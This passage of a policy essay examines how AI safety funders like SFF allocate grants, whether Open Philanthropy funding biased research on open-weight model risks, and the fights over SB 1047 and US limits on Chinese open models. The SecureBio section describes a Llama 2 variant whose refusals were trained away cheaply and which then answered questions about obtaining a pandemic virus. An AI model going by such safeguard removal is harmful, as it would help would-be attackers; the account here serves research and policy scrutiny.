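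With separate budgets, each recommender controls $333,000. The two who prefer the group give it their full budgets, because they value even the last dollar to it more than a dollar to the laboratory. The third gives everything to the laboratory.

| Method | Lobbying group | Open-model laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Majority controls the budget | $833,000 | $167,000 |
| Averaged values | $611,000 | $389,000 |
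| Equal separate budgets | $667,000 | $333,000 |

The laboratory gets the most money under averaging, because averaging counts how strongly the third recommender favors it. But averaging also gives recommenders a reason to exaggerate. If the third recommender claimed that the laboratory's first dollar was worth 100, the laboratory would get $825,000. Under separate budgets, the same claim would change nothing, because that recommender would still have only $333,000 to spend.

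SFF uses both methods. It adds a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated adviser whose values are an average of everyone's, and gives it a share of the money. In 2025 SFF weighted this average so that each recommender had equal influence, which should reduce the reward for exaggerating.

### When some recommenders think a grant does harm

So far, all three recommenders in the example have seen some good in both applicants. Now suppose the two who prefer the lobbying group think every dollar to the laboratory does harm, and value each one at −8. If those two control the budget, the lobbying group receives the whole million. Averaging gives the same result, because the average value of the laboratory's first dollar is −2. Separate budgets still give the laboratory $333,000, because the third recommender can spend that money without the others' agreement.

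By the majority's own figures, their $667,000 for the group does good worth about 4.4 million, an average of 6.67 per dollar. The laboratory's $333,000 does harm worth about 2.7 million, which cancels 60% of that good.

Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose a grant is harmful and each recommender has an independent 10% chance of wrongly supporting it. If one supporter is enough, three recommenders will fund it 27% of the time and twelve will fund it 72% of the time. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts the risk to about 3%. The same problem applies to publishing a model, since one developer can decide to do it alone.

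Requiring agreement has a drawback too, because a panel can miss good grants. Suppose an unusual grant would do a lot of good, but each recommender independently has only a 30% chance of seeing this. A panel of three will fund it 66% of the time if one supporter is enough, and 22% of the time if it needs two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts the risk of relying on one supporter so that it misses fewer such grants. It says it generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns readers not to treat the results as the group's average opinion.

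Recommenders who object can publicly "disendorse" a grant, but this doesn't block it. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, received two disendorsements but was still recommended for $119,000. The next year two recommenders opposed a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which was recommended for $667,000. Tallinn could still have refused either grant, so his final say offers some protection against the curse.

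A funder could also require wider agreement among its advisers for grants whose effects can't be undone. It can stop supporting a lobbying group that turns out to do harm, but nobody can recall a model once it is published. The funder could reasonably ask for more agreement before paying for the release of a very capable model than before paying for research on models that are already public.

### Grants that cancel out

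Separate budgets can also fund both sides of the same dispute. This example uses the original values and adds a third applicant, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. All three recommenders value its first dollar at 6, and the value again falls to zero at $1 million. Under separate budgets, the lobbying group gets $500,000, the laboratory $333,000 and the screening project $167,000. The third recommender gives nothing to screening because they always value the next dollar more at the laboratory.

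Suppose, as an extreme case, that each dollar to the laboratory cancels the effect of a dollar to the lobbying group. The group's net advantage is then $167,000. If each side moved $333,000 to screening, the group would keep that advantage and the screening project would have $833,000. Both sides would be better off, but each would have to trust the other to keep the bargain. Even without a bargain, a funder unsure which side is right has a reason to favour work that both sides value.

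Real grants rarely oppose one another so neatly. In 2025, SFF's recommenders backed both the AI Policy Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, which lean in opposite directions on regulation. But the grants do not show that either group used its money to work against the other.

An applicant with moderate support from many people can do well under averaging, even if it is nobody's favourite. The synthetic mean recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that SFF recommended for FAR.AI in 2025, more than all the human recommenders' shares combined.

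### SFF's three tracks

Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has divided its recommenders into three tracks, called Main, Fairness and Freedom. According to its *S-Process Tracks*, panels that look for agreement give too little support to some values that would benefit everyone, because people associate those values with the political left or right. SFF therefore wanted fairness and freedom each to have committed reviewers. It considers a society fair when arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power.

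The 2024 round had six recommenders in the Main Track and three each in the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. Half of the twelve agreed to be named, including Alexander, who was in the Main Track. Those named included people with very different views of open models. Irene Solaiman, in the Fairness Track, works for Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Mowshowitz, in the Freedom Track, thinks the most capable ones are unsafe to publish.

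SFF kept the tracks in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Solaiman and Mowshowitz in the same tracks as before.

| Recommenders | 2024 | 2025 | Named in 2024 | Named in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million | Irene Solaiman | Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár |
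| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson |
| Synthetic mean | $1.69 million | $3.58 million | None | None |

The separate budgets clearly affected the recommendations in 2024. The Fairness Track recommended $1.45 million, nearly two-thirds of its total, for seven applicants that received nothing from the other tracks or the synthetic mean. They included university research groups at Berkeley and Brown. The Main Track's largest recommendation was $1,508,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Freedom Track recommended $42,000 for it, and the Fairness Track recommended nothing.

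In 2025 the Freedom Track directed 41% of the money, up from 17%. The amount was more than three times the $4 million at the top of SFF's estimate. Only $1.11 million went to applicants who had asked to be considered under the Freedom Track alone. Recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so much that SFF considered the totals for each track less meaningful. SFF's new matching pledges may also have affected the totals, because the software boosted applicants who agreed to raise money elsewhere.

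The tracks do not match the sides in the dispute over open weights. The Freedom Track focuses on concerns about concentrated authority, which are a common reason for supporting open models, yet it recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI in 2025 while the Main Track recommended $46,000. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Bourgon and Soares, lead MIRI. SFF's 2021 rules barred recommenders from funding organisations in which they had a conflict of interest, which may explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz was in the Freedom Track, but the published figures do not show which of its members supported MIRI.

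The Fairness Track is just as hard to classify. It recommended $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose 2023 paper opposed publishing highly capable models, while the Main Track recommended nothing for the Centre. A recommender may admire an organisation's research but disagree with its best-known paper, or care more about another part of its work.

SFF planned to keep all three tracks in 2026, with $10 million to $20 million for Main and $2 million to $4 million for each of the others. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders.

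### What donors will not pay for

No allocation method can direct money to a group that the donor refuses to fund. In the original example, if the donor would not fund an open-model laboratory, the third adviser's $333,000 would go to the lobbying group instead. The lobbying group would then get the full million, even though that adviser much preferred the laboratory.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, is Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, but it does not take all of Coefficient Giving's advice. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Good Ventures passes up some outstanding opportunities. It gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but not be a good fit for the foundation. The example does not include publishers of open models, and Coefficient Giving's earlier grant to EleutherAI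 suggests that there is no blanket refusal to support them.

A donor may refuse a grant because of a sincere disagreement or because of how the grant would look. Lightcone Commons complains that funders often police their grantees' associations and reputations, and care more about good publicity than about results. It wants those funders to use its own platform, so it has a reason to make the alternatives look bad. But reputation probably matters a lot when the money supports political work, since opponents can use a donor's name against the recipient.

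The law also limits what funders can do. SFF can recommend grants to charities in any country except those considered adversaries of the United States, which would presumably exclude Chinese groups that publish open models. For companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, SFF may demand stronger commitments to open-source development, to show that it has spent charitable money responsibly under American law. This could push a company to publish its work for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

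### Why policy groups want several funders

Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups especially need varied funders, because who funds them affects how people receive them. A conservative group gains credibility from having conservative donors, as does a group working on European law from having European donors. Coefficient Giving therefore usually advises donors in this field on their own giving rather than pooling their money in one fund. The same reasoning would apply to groups that lobby on open weights. Lawmakers may discount an argument for release if Nvidia paid for it, or an argument for restriction if it comes from a group that depends on a single wealthy donor.

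Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees also want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budgets. If a group will accept no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. An outside donor can therefore influence twice as much spending as they donate.

Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the weakest AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. This is its own estimate, from an article meant to attract donors. The claim is still plausible, because Good Ventures leaves some grants unfunded for reasons other than quality, and these may be better than the weakest ones it accepts.

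If there were more funders, they could also correct one another's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that another fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of this work. A publisher of open models would likewise benefit from having somewhere else to apply, though each new funder also makes the unilateralist's curse more likely.

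Some donors worry that supporting a partisan group will turn the other party against AI safety. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that this fear is mistaken when a cause is popular. The post points out that Donald Trump backed down on tariffs after intense partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular, and it recommends funding right-wing groups as well. The argument is stronger for regulating AI companies, which the post considers popular, than for rules on model weights, which most voters have probably never thought about.

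The next donors may be less varied than Coefficient Giving hopes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of money depended on AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) counts employees of the leading laboratories among the field's funders and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. A fall in AI companies' value could therefore reduce many donors' giving at once, however many recommenders they consult.

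## Has funding biased the research on open models?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded some of the research behind the case for restriction. In late 2023 a critic suggested that it had bought the conclusions it wanted. The dispute was about biological weapons, and several of the researchers involved replied publicly, so outsiders can check much of it.

### The SecureBio study

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks. Some knew no biology, while others were graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants had to pretend to be terrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and to say so openly in their questions.

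The participants put these questions to two versions of Meta's largest Llama 2 model, and could also search the web. One version still had its safety training. Other developers had made the second, nicknamed "Spicy", by training the refusals away for about $200. The questions were blatant because the team wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would refuse any request of this kind.

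The ordinary version almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. The team compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information a person would need. After one to three hours, nobody had all of it, though one participant came very close. Whenever participants had missed something, the researchers questioned Spicy themselves and found it could supply the answer, but they already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. Participants lost a lot of time to facts and references the models made up.

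Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain such weapons, however good the models' safeguards were. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it, but they did not propose a ban.

The study had no control group that used only the internet, so it cannot show how much the model helped. The researchers drew up their checklist from published papers and online sources, so an expert could already find everything on it. Kaufman, the SecureBio employee who had found the paper's aim unclear, wanted a follow-up with a group that had no language model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but traders on a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%.

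A control group would not have been enough with so few people. Suppose the team had given nine participants the model and eight only the internet. Even if four of the nine had completed the checklist and none of the eight had, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

### The charge

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn assessed the evidence that open models would help people make biological weapons. As a sample, 1a3orn checked every citation on the subject in the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, which opposed releasing some future models. In 1a3orn's view, good evidence would show that a model provides information people can't easily find elsewhere, and that lacking this information is what stops them from making a weapon.

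One chain of citations starts with the paper's statement that AI models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous biological research. Seger and colleagues give two sources for this. One is an overview of the biological risks from AI. According to 1a3orn, it contains no experiments, leaves open whether language models teach such subjects better than a search engine, and calls the risks "still largely speculative". The overview in turn cites the other source, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*

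Soice and colleagues describe a one-hour class exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, then reported what they had learned. There was no comparison group. In their methods section, Soice and colleagues say this was "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". In their abstract, they state much more boldly that language models will make pandemic-causing agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them.

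Both references therefore trace back to one classroom exercise with nine to twelve people. 1a3orn found the same exercise cited in a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks and in a statement from a biosecurity meeting, which the policy paper also cites. A reader who saw all these documents could easily mistake one exercise for several independent findings.

The exercise is also weak evidence about open weights in particular, because the groups used closed models such as GPT-4 as well as open ones. Soice and colleagues recommended independent testing before release, screening of DNA orders, and removing the most dangerous publications from training data, but they did not ask developers to keep weights private. *Deep Ignorance* later used this kind of data filtering to make open models safer.

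The best evidence 1a3orn found came from Anthropic, whose outside experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. Anthropic said the models' effect on biological risk was probably small but could become serious within two or three years. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not publish the data, so outsiders could not check this judgement. The SecureBio study came out too late for the policy paper to cite, but 1a3orn reviewed it and found that it was missing the same comparison as the class exercise.

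1a3orn then traced the funding and wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the weak papers. The post lists about $1.4 million for SecureBio, where two of the class exercise's authors worked, half a million dollars for the think tank linked to the biosecurity statement, and $77,000 for the overview's author. It also lists at least $4 million for the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several of the policy paper's authors worked.

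1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know the answer and, through an oversight, paid for studies that could not provide it. Or it might have wanted something scientific enough to footnote in papers arguing for a ban. 1a3orn thought the real explanation could lie in between, but doubted that anyone was aiming the research at the truth. Nothing in the chain except Anthropic's unpublished data could have shown that open models were safe.

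The criticism of the evidence is convincing, but the funding figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. More than four-fifths of the listed money went to the two organisations that cited the weak evidence, not to the people who produced it. The figures also cover grants to organisations and individuals, which may have paid for unrelated work. Soice and colleagues name no funder in their acknowledgements. The clearest link is in the SecureBio study, whose authors state that Open Philanthropy funded it.

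### The replies

One of the SecureBio study's authors replied to 1a3orn's post on LessWrong. The author agreed that a control group would have made the study much more rigorous, but said the team had considered one and decided against it "for various reasons". The author also accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from beginners.

But the author maintained that future models would help with weapons research. A language model can act as a cheap tutor, explaining an experiment and suggesting what to try when it fails. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research would be different.

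1a3orn objected that the same argument would have condemned search engines, which also make it easier to learn about dangerous subjects, and that an experiment on Llama 2 added little if the claim was about future models. The objection is right about the danger from beginners, but the experiment did provide evidence on how well safeguards survive. It didn't need a control group to show that Spicy answered questions the ordinary model refused.

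The team revised the paper on 1 November 2023, after the first critics complained that the researchers had given Spicy extra training on virology papers and then blamed the model for the information it contained. The new version says this training made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn pointed out that the paper reports no experiment comparing the model with and without it.

Others defended the policy paper by pointing to its caveat about existing models. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between current and future models, but replied that the paper's warning about the next generation undercut the caveat. 1a3orn had treated the paper as representative partly because people in AI policy had praised it, but all four people cited for this turned out to be among its authors. One of them disputed that they had praised it, but called the criticism of its biological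 sources valid.

A commenter who had worked for 18 months at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could remember the funder asking for work on a specific subject only once, when it requested a set of case studies on standards. The commenter believed that even grants restricted to one project had funded the organisation's own ideas. This is useful evidence that the funder rarely gave direct instructions, but researchers can guess what a funder wants without being told.

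The same commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher there had argued in a paper that developing a working weapon is far harder than learning how to make one, which is a reason to worry less about language models. 1a3orn had cited the paper and complained that neither LessWrong nor the institute's own website seemed to mention it. So even if Open Philanthropy was paying for a conclusion, it was also funding people who disagreed with that conclusion. The neglect of the paper suggests that any bias came more from what people chose to read and cite than from what was funded.

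Another commenter blamed deference, saying that many people who worked on AI alignment had accepted the headline results without looking closely at the biology, because it was outside their field. The commenter admitted doing some of this. Researchers also withhold details that could help an attacker, which makes their claims harder to check.

A commenter from SecureBio thought this secrecy explained a lot, because people in the field may base their views partly on evidence they can't safely publish. The commenter accepted that someone who had misread such evidence would still be wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information has to be above reproach, and should invite critics to work with it and pay them for their time.

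Some of the funder's supporters agreed about the evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a charitable movement that Open Philanthropy has long backed. A post there, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, said policy papers were making overconfident claims and called for better experiments. It did not discuss the charge against Open Philanthropy, and a commenter objected, arguing that a funder guilty of either poor oversight or deliberate propaganda would not deserve the movement's support.

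Later work mostly supports 1a3orn's view of the 2023 evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that studies were often speculative or had weak methods, and that current models did not seem to pose an immediate risk. Controlled trials have since found no significant benefit from the models they tested, which are now old. Those trials also count against the idea that research on this subject can reach only one conclusion.

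### Fellows in Washington

The press was investigating the same funder that autumn. In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon suggested that the fellows were pushing catastrophic risk to the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of other concerns and to the benefit of leading AI companies. Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert in Fortune.

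The fellowships came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes it as a non-profit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Open Philanthropy was its first funder, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the initial grant at $2.9 million.

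Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices the majority leader had chosen to look into AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network was distorting how policymakers discussed AI safety. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing system, which she believed Open Philanthropy wanted, would protect the few large companies able to comply with it.

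Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, a conservative magazine that summarised the Politico report, he denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in screening, training or placing the fellows. He said Horizon's founders had at first run the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly.

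His answer addresses whether Open Philanthropy chose the fellows, but the founders could have shared its views and picked people who did too. On the other hand, the reports show who paid the fellows but don't show that any office changed its position because of them. Offices already worried about AI would be more likely to want such a fellow. Measuring the fellows' influence would require comparing similar offices with and without one.

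### The same test for companies

Companies that gain from open models also pay for research and advocacy. Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence of added risk insufficient. That conclusion suited the companies that employed some of them, including GitHub, Mozilla AI, Meta and Hugging Face.

However, their method could have produced findings unwelcome to companies that publish or host open models, and for fake sexual images it did. This makes the paper stronger evidence than a study that could only have reassured people.

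The paper may still favour openness by requiring more proof of risks than of benefits. Someone who claims that open models are dangerous has to complete six steps, including giving evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the limits of each benefit, but they have no similar checklist for claims that open models spread power or speed up science. Their employers need not have influenced this choice, since academics who value openness might have made it anyway.

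Citations on this side can also exaggerate, by turning "researchers found too little evidence of danger" into "researchers found no danger". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, correctly says in its summary of the paper that the evidence was lacking in many cases. This is only one summary, so it doesn't show how others use the paper.

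OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are harder to judge for bias. Its researchers could have found that the altered model reached the "High" risk level, which would have been a strong reason not to release gpt-oss. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders know only about the model it chose to release, so they can't tell how often such tests have stopped a release.

The July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights is easier to judge because it is advocacy by companies, including Microsoft, that have a commercial interest in the outcome. That interest does not make the letter's arguments wrong, but the companies' support does not show whether open models are safe.

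Nvidia's $77 million commitment to Ai2 is closer to Open Philanthropy's grants. Nvidia seems to have chosen an organisation that already agreed with it. It announced its support in August 2025, and Ai2's OLMo was already on Kapoor and colleagues' list of open models in February 2024. By the standard that 1a3orn applied to Open Philanthropy, however, Nvidia paid for Ai2's argument that outsiders should be able to examine a model's data and code.

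### Orders, selection and shared beliefs

A funder can bias research through its choice of teams, without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose ten equally careful teams apply for grants, and five expect to find that open models are dangerous while five expect the opposite. If the funder supports four of the worried teams and one of the others, 80% of the studies will come from people who expected danger. Every team may report its results honestly, but the worried teams may ask different questions and be slower to notice a missing control group when a result matches what they expected.

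| Source of bias | How it works | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Directed results | The funder asks for a conclusion or punishes an unwelcome one | Grant terms, emails, drafts changed at the funder's request, suppressed studies |
| Selection of grantees | The funder picks people who already expect that conclusion | Rejected proposals from sceptics that were as good as the ones it accepted |
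| Shared beliefs | Researchers and readers already agree, so they check agreeable studies less carefully | The same mistakes among people without the funder's money, and sound opposing studies that few people cite |

No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy directed the results of the 2023 studies. Kaufman published his criticism while working at SecureBio and says nobody reviewed it beforehand, which also suggests that control was not tight. Outsiders have not seen the grant agreement or the team's early drafts, so a confidential email could still show that the funder directed the results.

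Selection is more likely, and hard to avoid entirely. Kevin Esvelt, the senior author of both the SecureBio study and the class exercise, had already warned in 2022 that thousands of people might become able to release new pandemics. A funder that shares this fear has good reason to support him. Open Philanthropy does not publish the applications it rejects, so it is not known whether it turned away equally good researchers who disagreed. Its later grant to EleutherAI shows that supporting open release did not rule out an applicant, but that grant was for interpretability, not biological risk.

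Shared beliefs are the explanation with the most direct support. A commenter admitted to accepting headline results without checking them, and several documents cited a classroom exercise that its own authors had called unrigorous. But a funder can strengthen shared beliefs by paying for the organisations, conferences and fellowships where people meet. If those people repeat each other's claims, it becomes difficult to distinguish the effects of selection from those of shared belief.

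If a funder opened its records, an independent researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups held similar views beforehand but the winners later reported more danger, the money probably affected their findings. If the two groups reported similar results but the funder had rejected most sceptics before the final choice, the funder's selection of applicants would be the better explanation. Reviewers could also judge the studies' methods with the results and funders' names removed. If they rejected designs that the AI safety community had accepted regardless of who paid for them, shared beliefs would be the likelier cause.

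## How has the disagreement shaped advocacy, and can the two sides work together?

The first big legislative fight over open weights was about California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group.

### What SB 1047 would have required

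The final version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

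An early draft of the bill defined a shutdown as stopping every copy and altered version of a model, and developers of open models objected that they could never comply. Legislators narrowed the definition to copies under the developer's control. Meta would have needed the ability to stop a model in its own data centres, but not on someone else's computer.

However, the developer still had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning them. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible if someone had removed a covered model's refusals as cheaply as others had removed Llama 2's.

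The bill also included a kind of marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. A developer could have defended an open release by showing that the model's dangerous answers were already in textbooks, but this defense would not have covered a model that carried out attacks by itself.

### Who backed it and who opposed it

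Most of the AI safety community supported the bill, including Alexander, Mowshowitz and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. Anthropic asked for changes in July and, after Wiener made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

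EleutherAI was the clearest exception. It joined Hugging Face and Mozilla in a letter to legislators that raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source development. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. This put a research group that publishes models for safety reasons on the same side as companies that mostly objected to regulation in general.

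Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Would it have restricted open models?

Mowshowitz still says that the bill "would not have meaningfully restricted open models" and complains that opponents keep saying it would have banned them. The bill's thresholds support his claim for the models of 2024. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the limit, and the computing time cost roughly $62 million at $2 per chip-hour.

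Opponents were thinking about future models. Meta was likely to cross both thresholds soon, and no developer knew how to make safeguards that would survive tampering. Whether Meta could publish such a model would then have depended on what a court considered reasonable care. If it meant using the best available techniques, Meta could have published its model after testing it thoroughly. If it meant keeping the risk low whatever others did to the weights, no developer could ever have published a sufficiently capable model. Because of the veto, no court had to choose between these readings.

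The bill might also have missed dangerous open models such as Kimi K3. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so it uses perhaps 50 billion of its weights for each token. At the usual six operations per weight per token, Moonshot would have needed about 330 trillion tokens of training data to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3. This calculation is rough, because some parts of the network always run and later stages of training also use computing power. But K3 may well fall below the threshold, even though it has completed an attack on a simulated company network. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but not the $100 million one.

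Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down, nor does it forbid them to release a dangerous one. Mowshowitz says the FRONTIER Act, the 2026 federal bill with a licensing scheme, would mostly turn SB 53 and a similar New York law into national rules.

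### Washington considers restricting Chinese models

Two years after the veto, the pressure for restriction came from officials worried about China. The Trump administration had already considered several measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One was to put Chinese AI laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List; American companies need a licence to supply organisations on that list. Another would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also discussed supply-chain rules and a public warning about Chinese laboratories. Colleagues who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all the plans.

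Kimi K3 revived them in July 2026, after some of those colleagues had left. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the list.

The administration's main public complaint was about theft. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as a useful way to make smaller models but condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that committed theft.

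### The industry letter

Microsoft organised a response, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that more than 20 other technology companies joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing it on the first day. By 2 August, Willison counted 235 signatories, including Lambert's Interconnects, EleutherAI and Goodfire.

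Much of the letter Microsoft published is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. Its safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which many outsiders can inspect and repair. They asked the government for shared data sets, evaluation tools, and more computing power for researchers and start-ups. They also wanted any protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

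Mowshowitz objects that the comparison with software mostly fails. A programmer can read source code, see the mistake and fix it, but nobody can find a dangerous tendency by reading trillions of weights. Interpretability researchers are trying to make that kind of inspection possible, but their methods are still much less reliable than reading code. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which helps explain why it would sign.

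### Anthropic refuses to sign

OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, but added their names over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He says that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He admits that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that was never his aim.

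He asked for three other measures. The first was to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop smuggling. The second was to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the best American models despite having fewer chips. The third was mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

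The letter and the statement overlap more than the public quarrel suggested.

| Question | Industry letter | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open weights? | No | No |
| What should it do about distillation? | Protect ordinary uses, and deal with unlawful ones through targeted laws and contracts | The same, with a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Do open models help defenders more than attackers? | Yes, by spreading defensive ability | At least as likely the opposite, especially in biology |
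| Should tests be compulsory before release? | No such request, though it supports rigorous evaluation | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models |
| Should the US limit China's access to chips? | Not discussed | Yes |

The main disagreement is about compulsory testing. The signatories could accept evaluations that inform customers and researchers, but a compulsory test might prevent a release. Anthropic could also pass such a test more easily, since an open model would have to be safe even after strangers had altered it. So although Amodei's proposal formally treats open and closed models equally, it would probably stop more open ones, which would be appropriate if they are more dangerous.

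### What Washington has done since

The first federal testing scheme did the reverse of what Amodei had asked. In August the White House settled on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American companies' open-weight models are exempt. The models that a provider can still correct or withdraw therefore get the most scrutiny.

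Other measures depend on where a model was made. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek, and the order became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order covers most civilian agencies and includes technology that other developers built with DeepSeek's models. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) notes that the department did not specify the threats behind its decision.

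Congress is considering wider limits on government purchases. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would place similar limits on the Department of Defense. It names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and also covers models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, and the administration had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

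That list may be less effective against open weights than the July reports implied. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on it, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in a report with the House's select committee on China. Zhipu still published GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. A listing can cut off chips and paid services, but people can keep sharing files that are already online.

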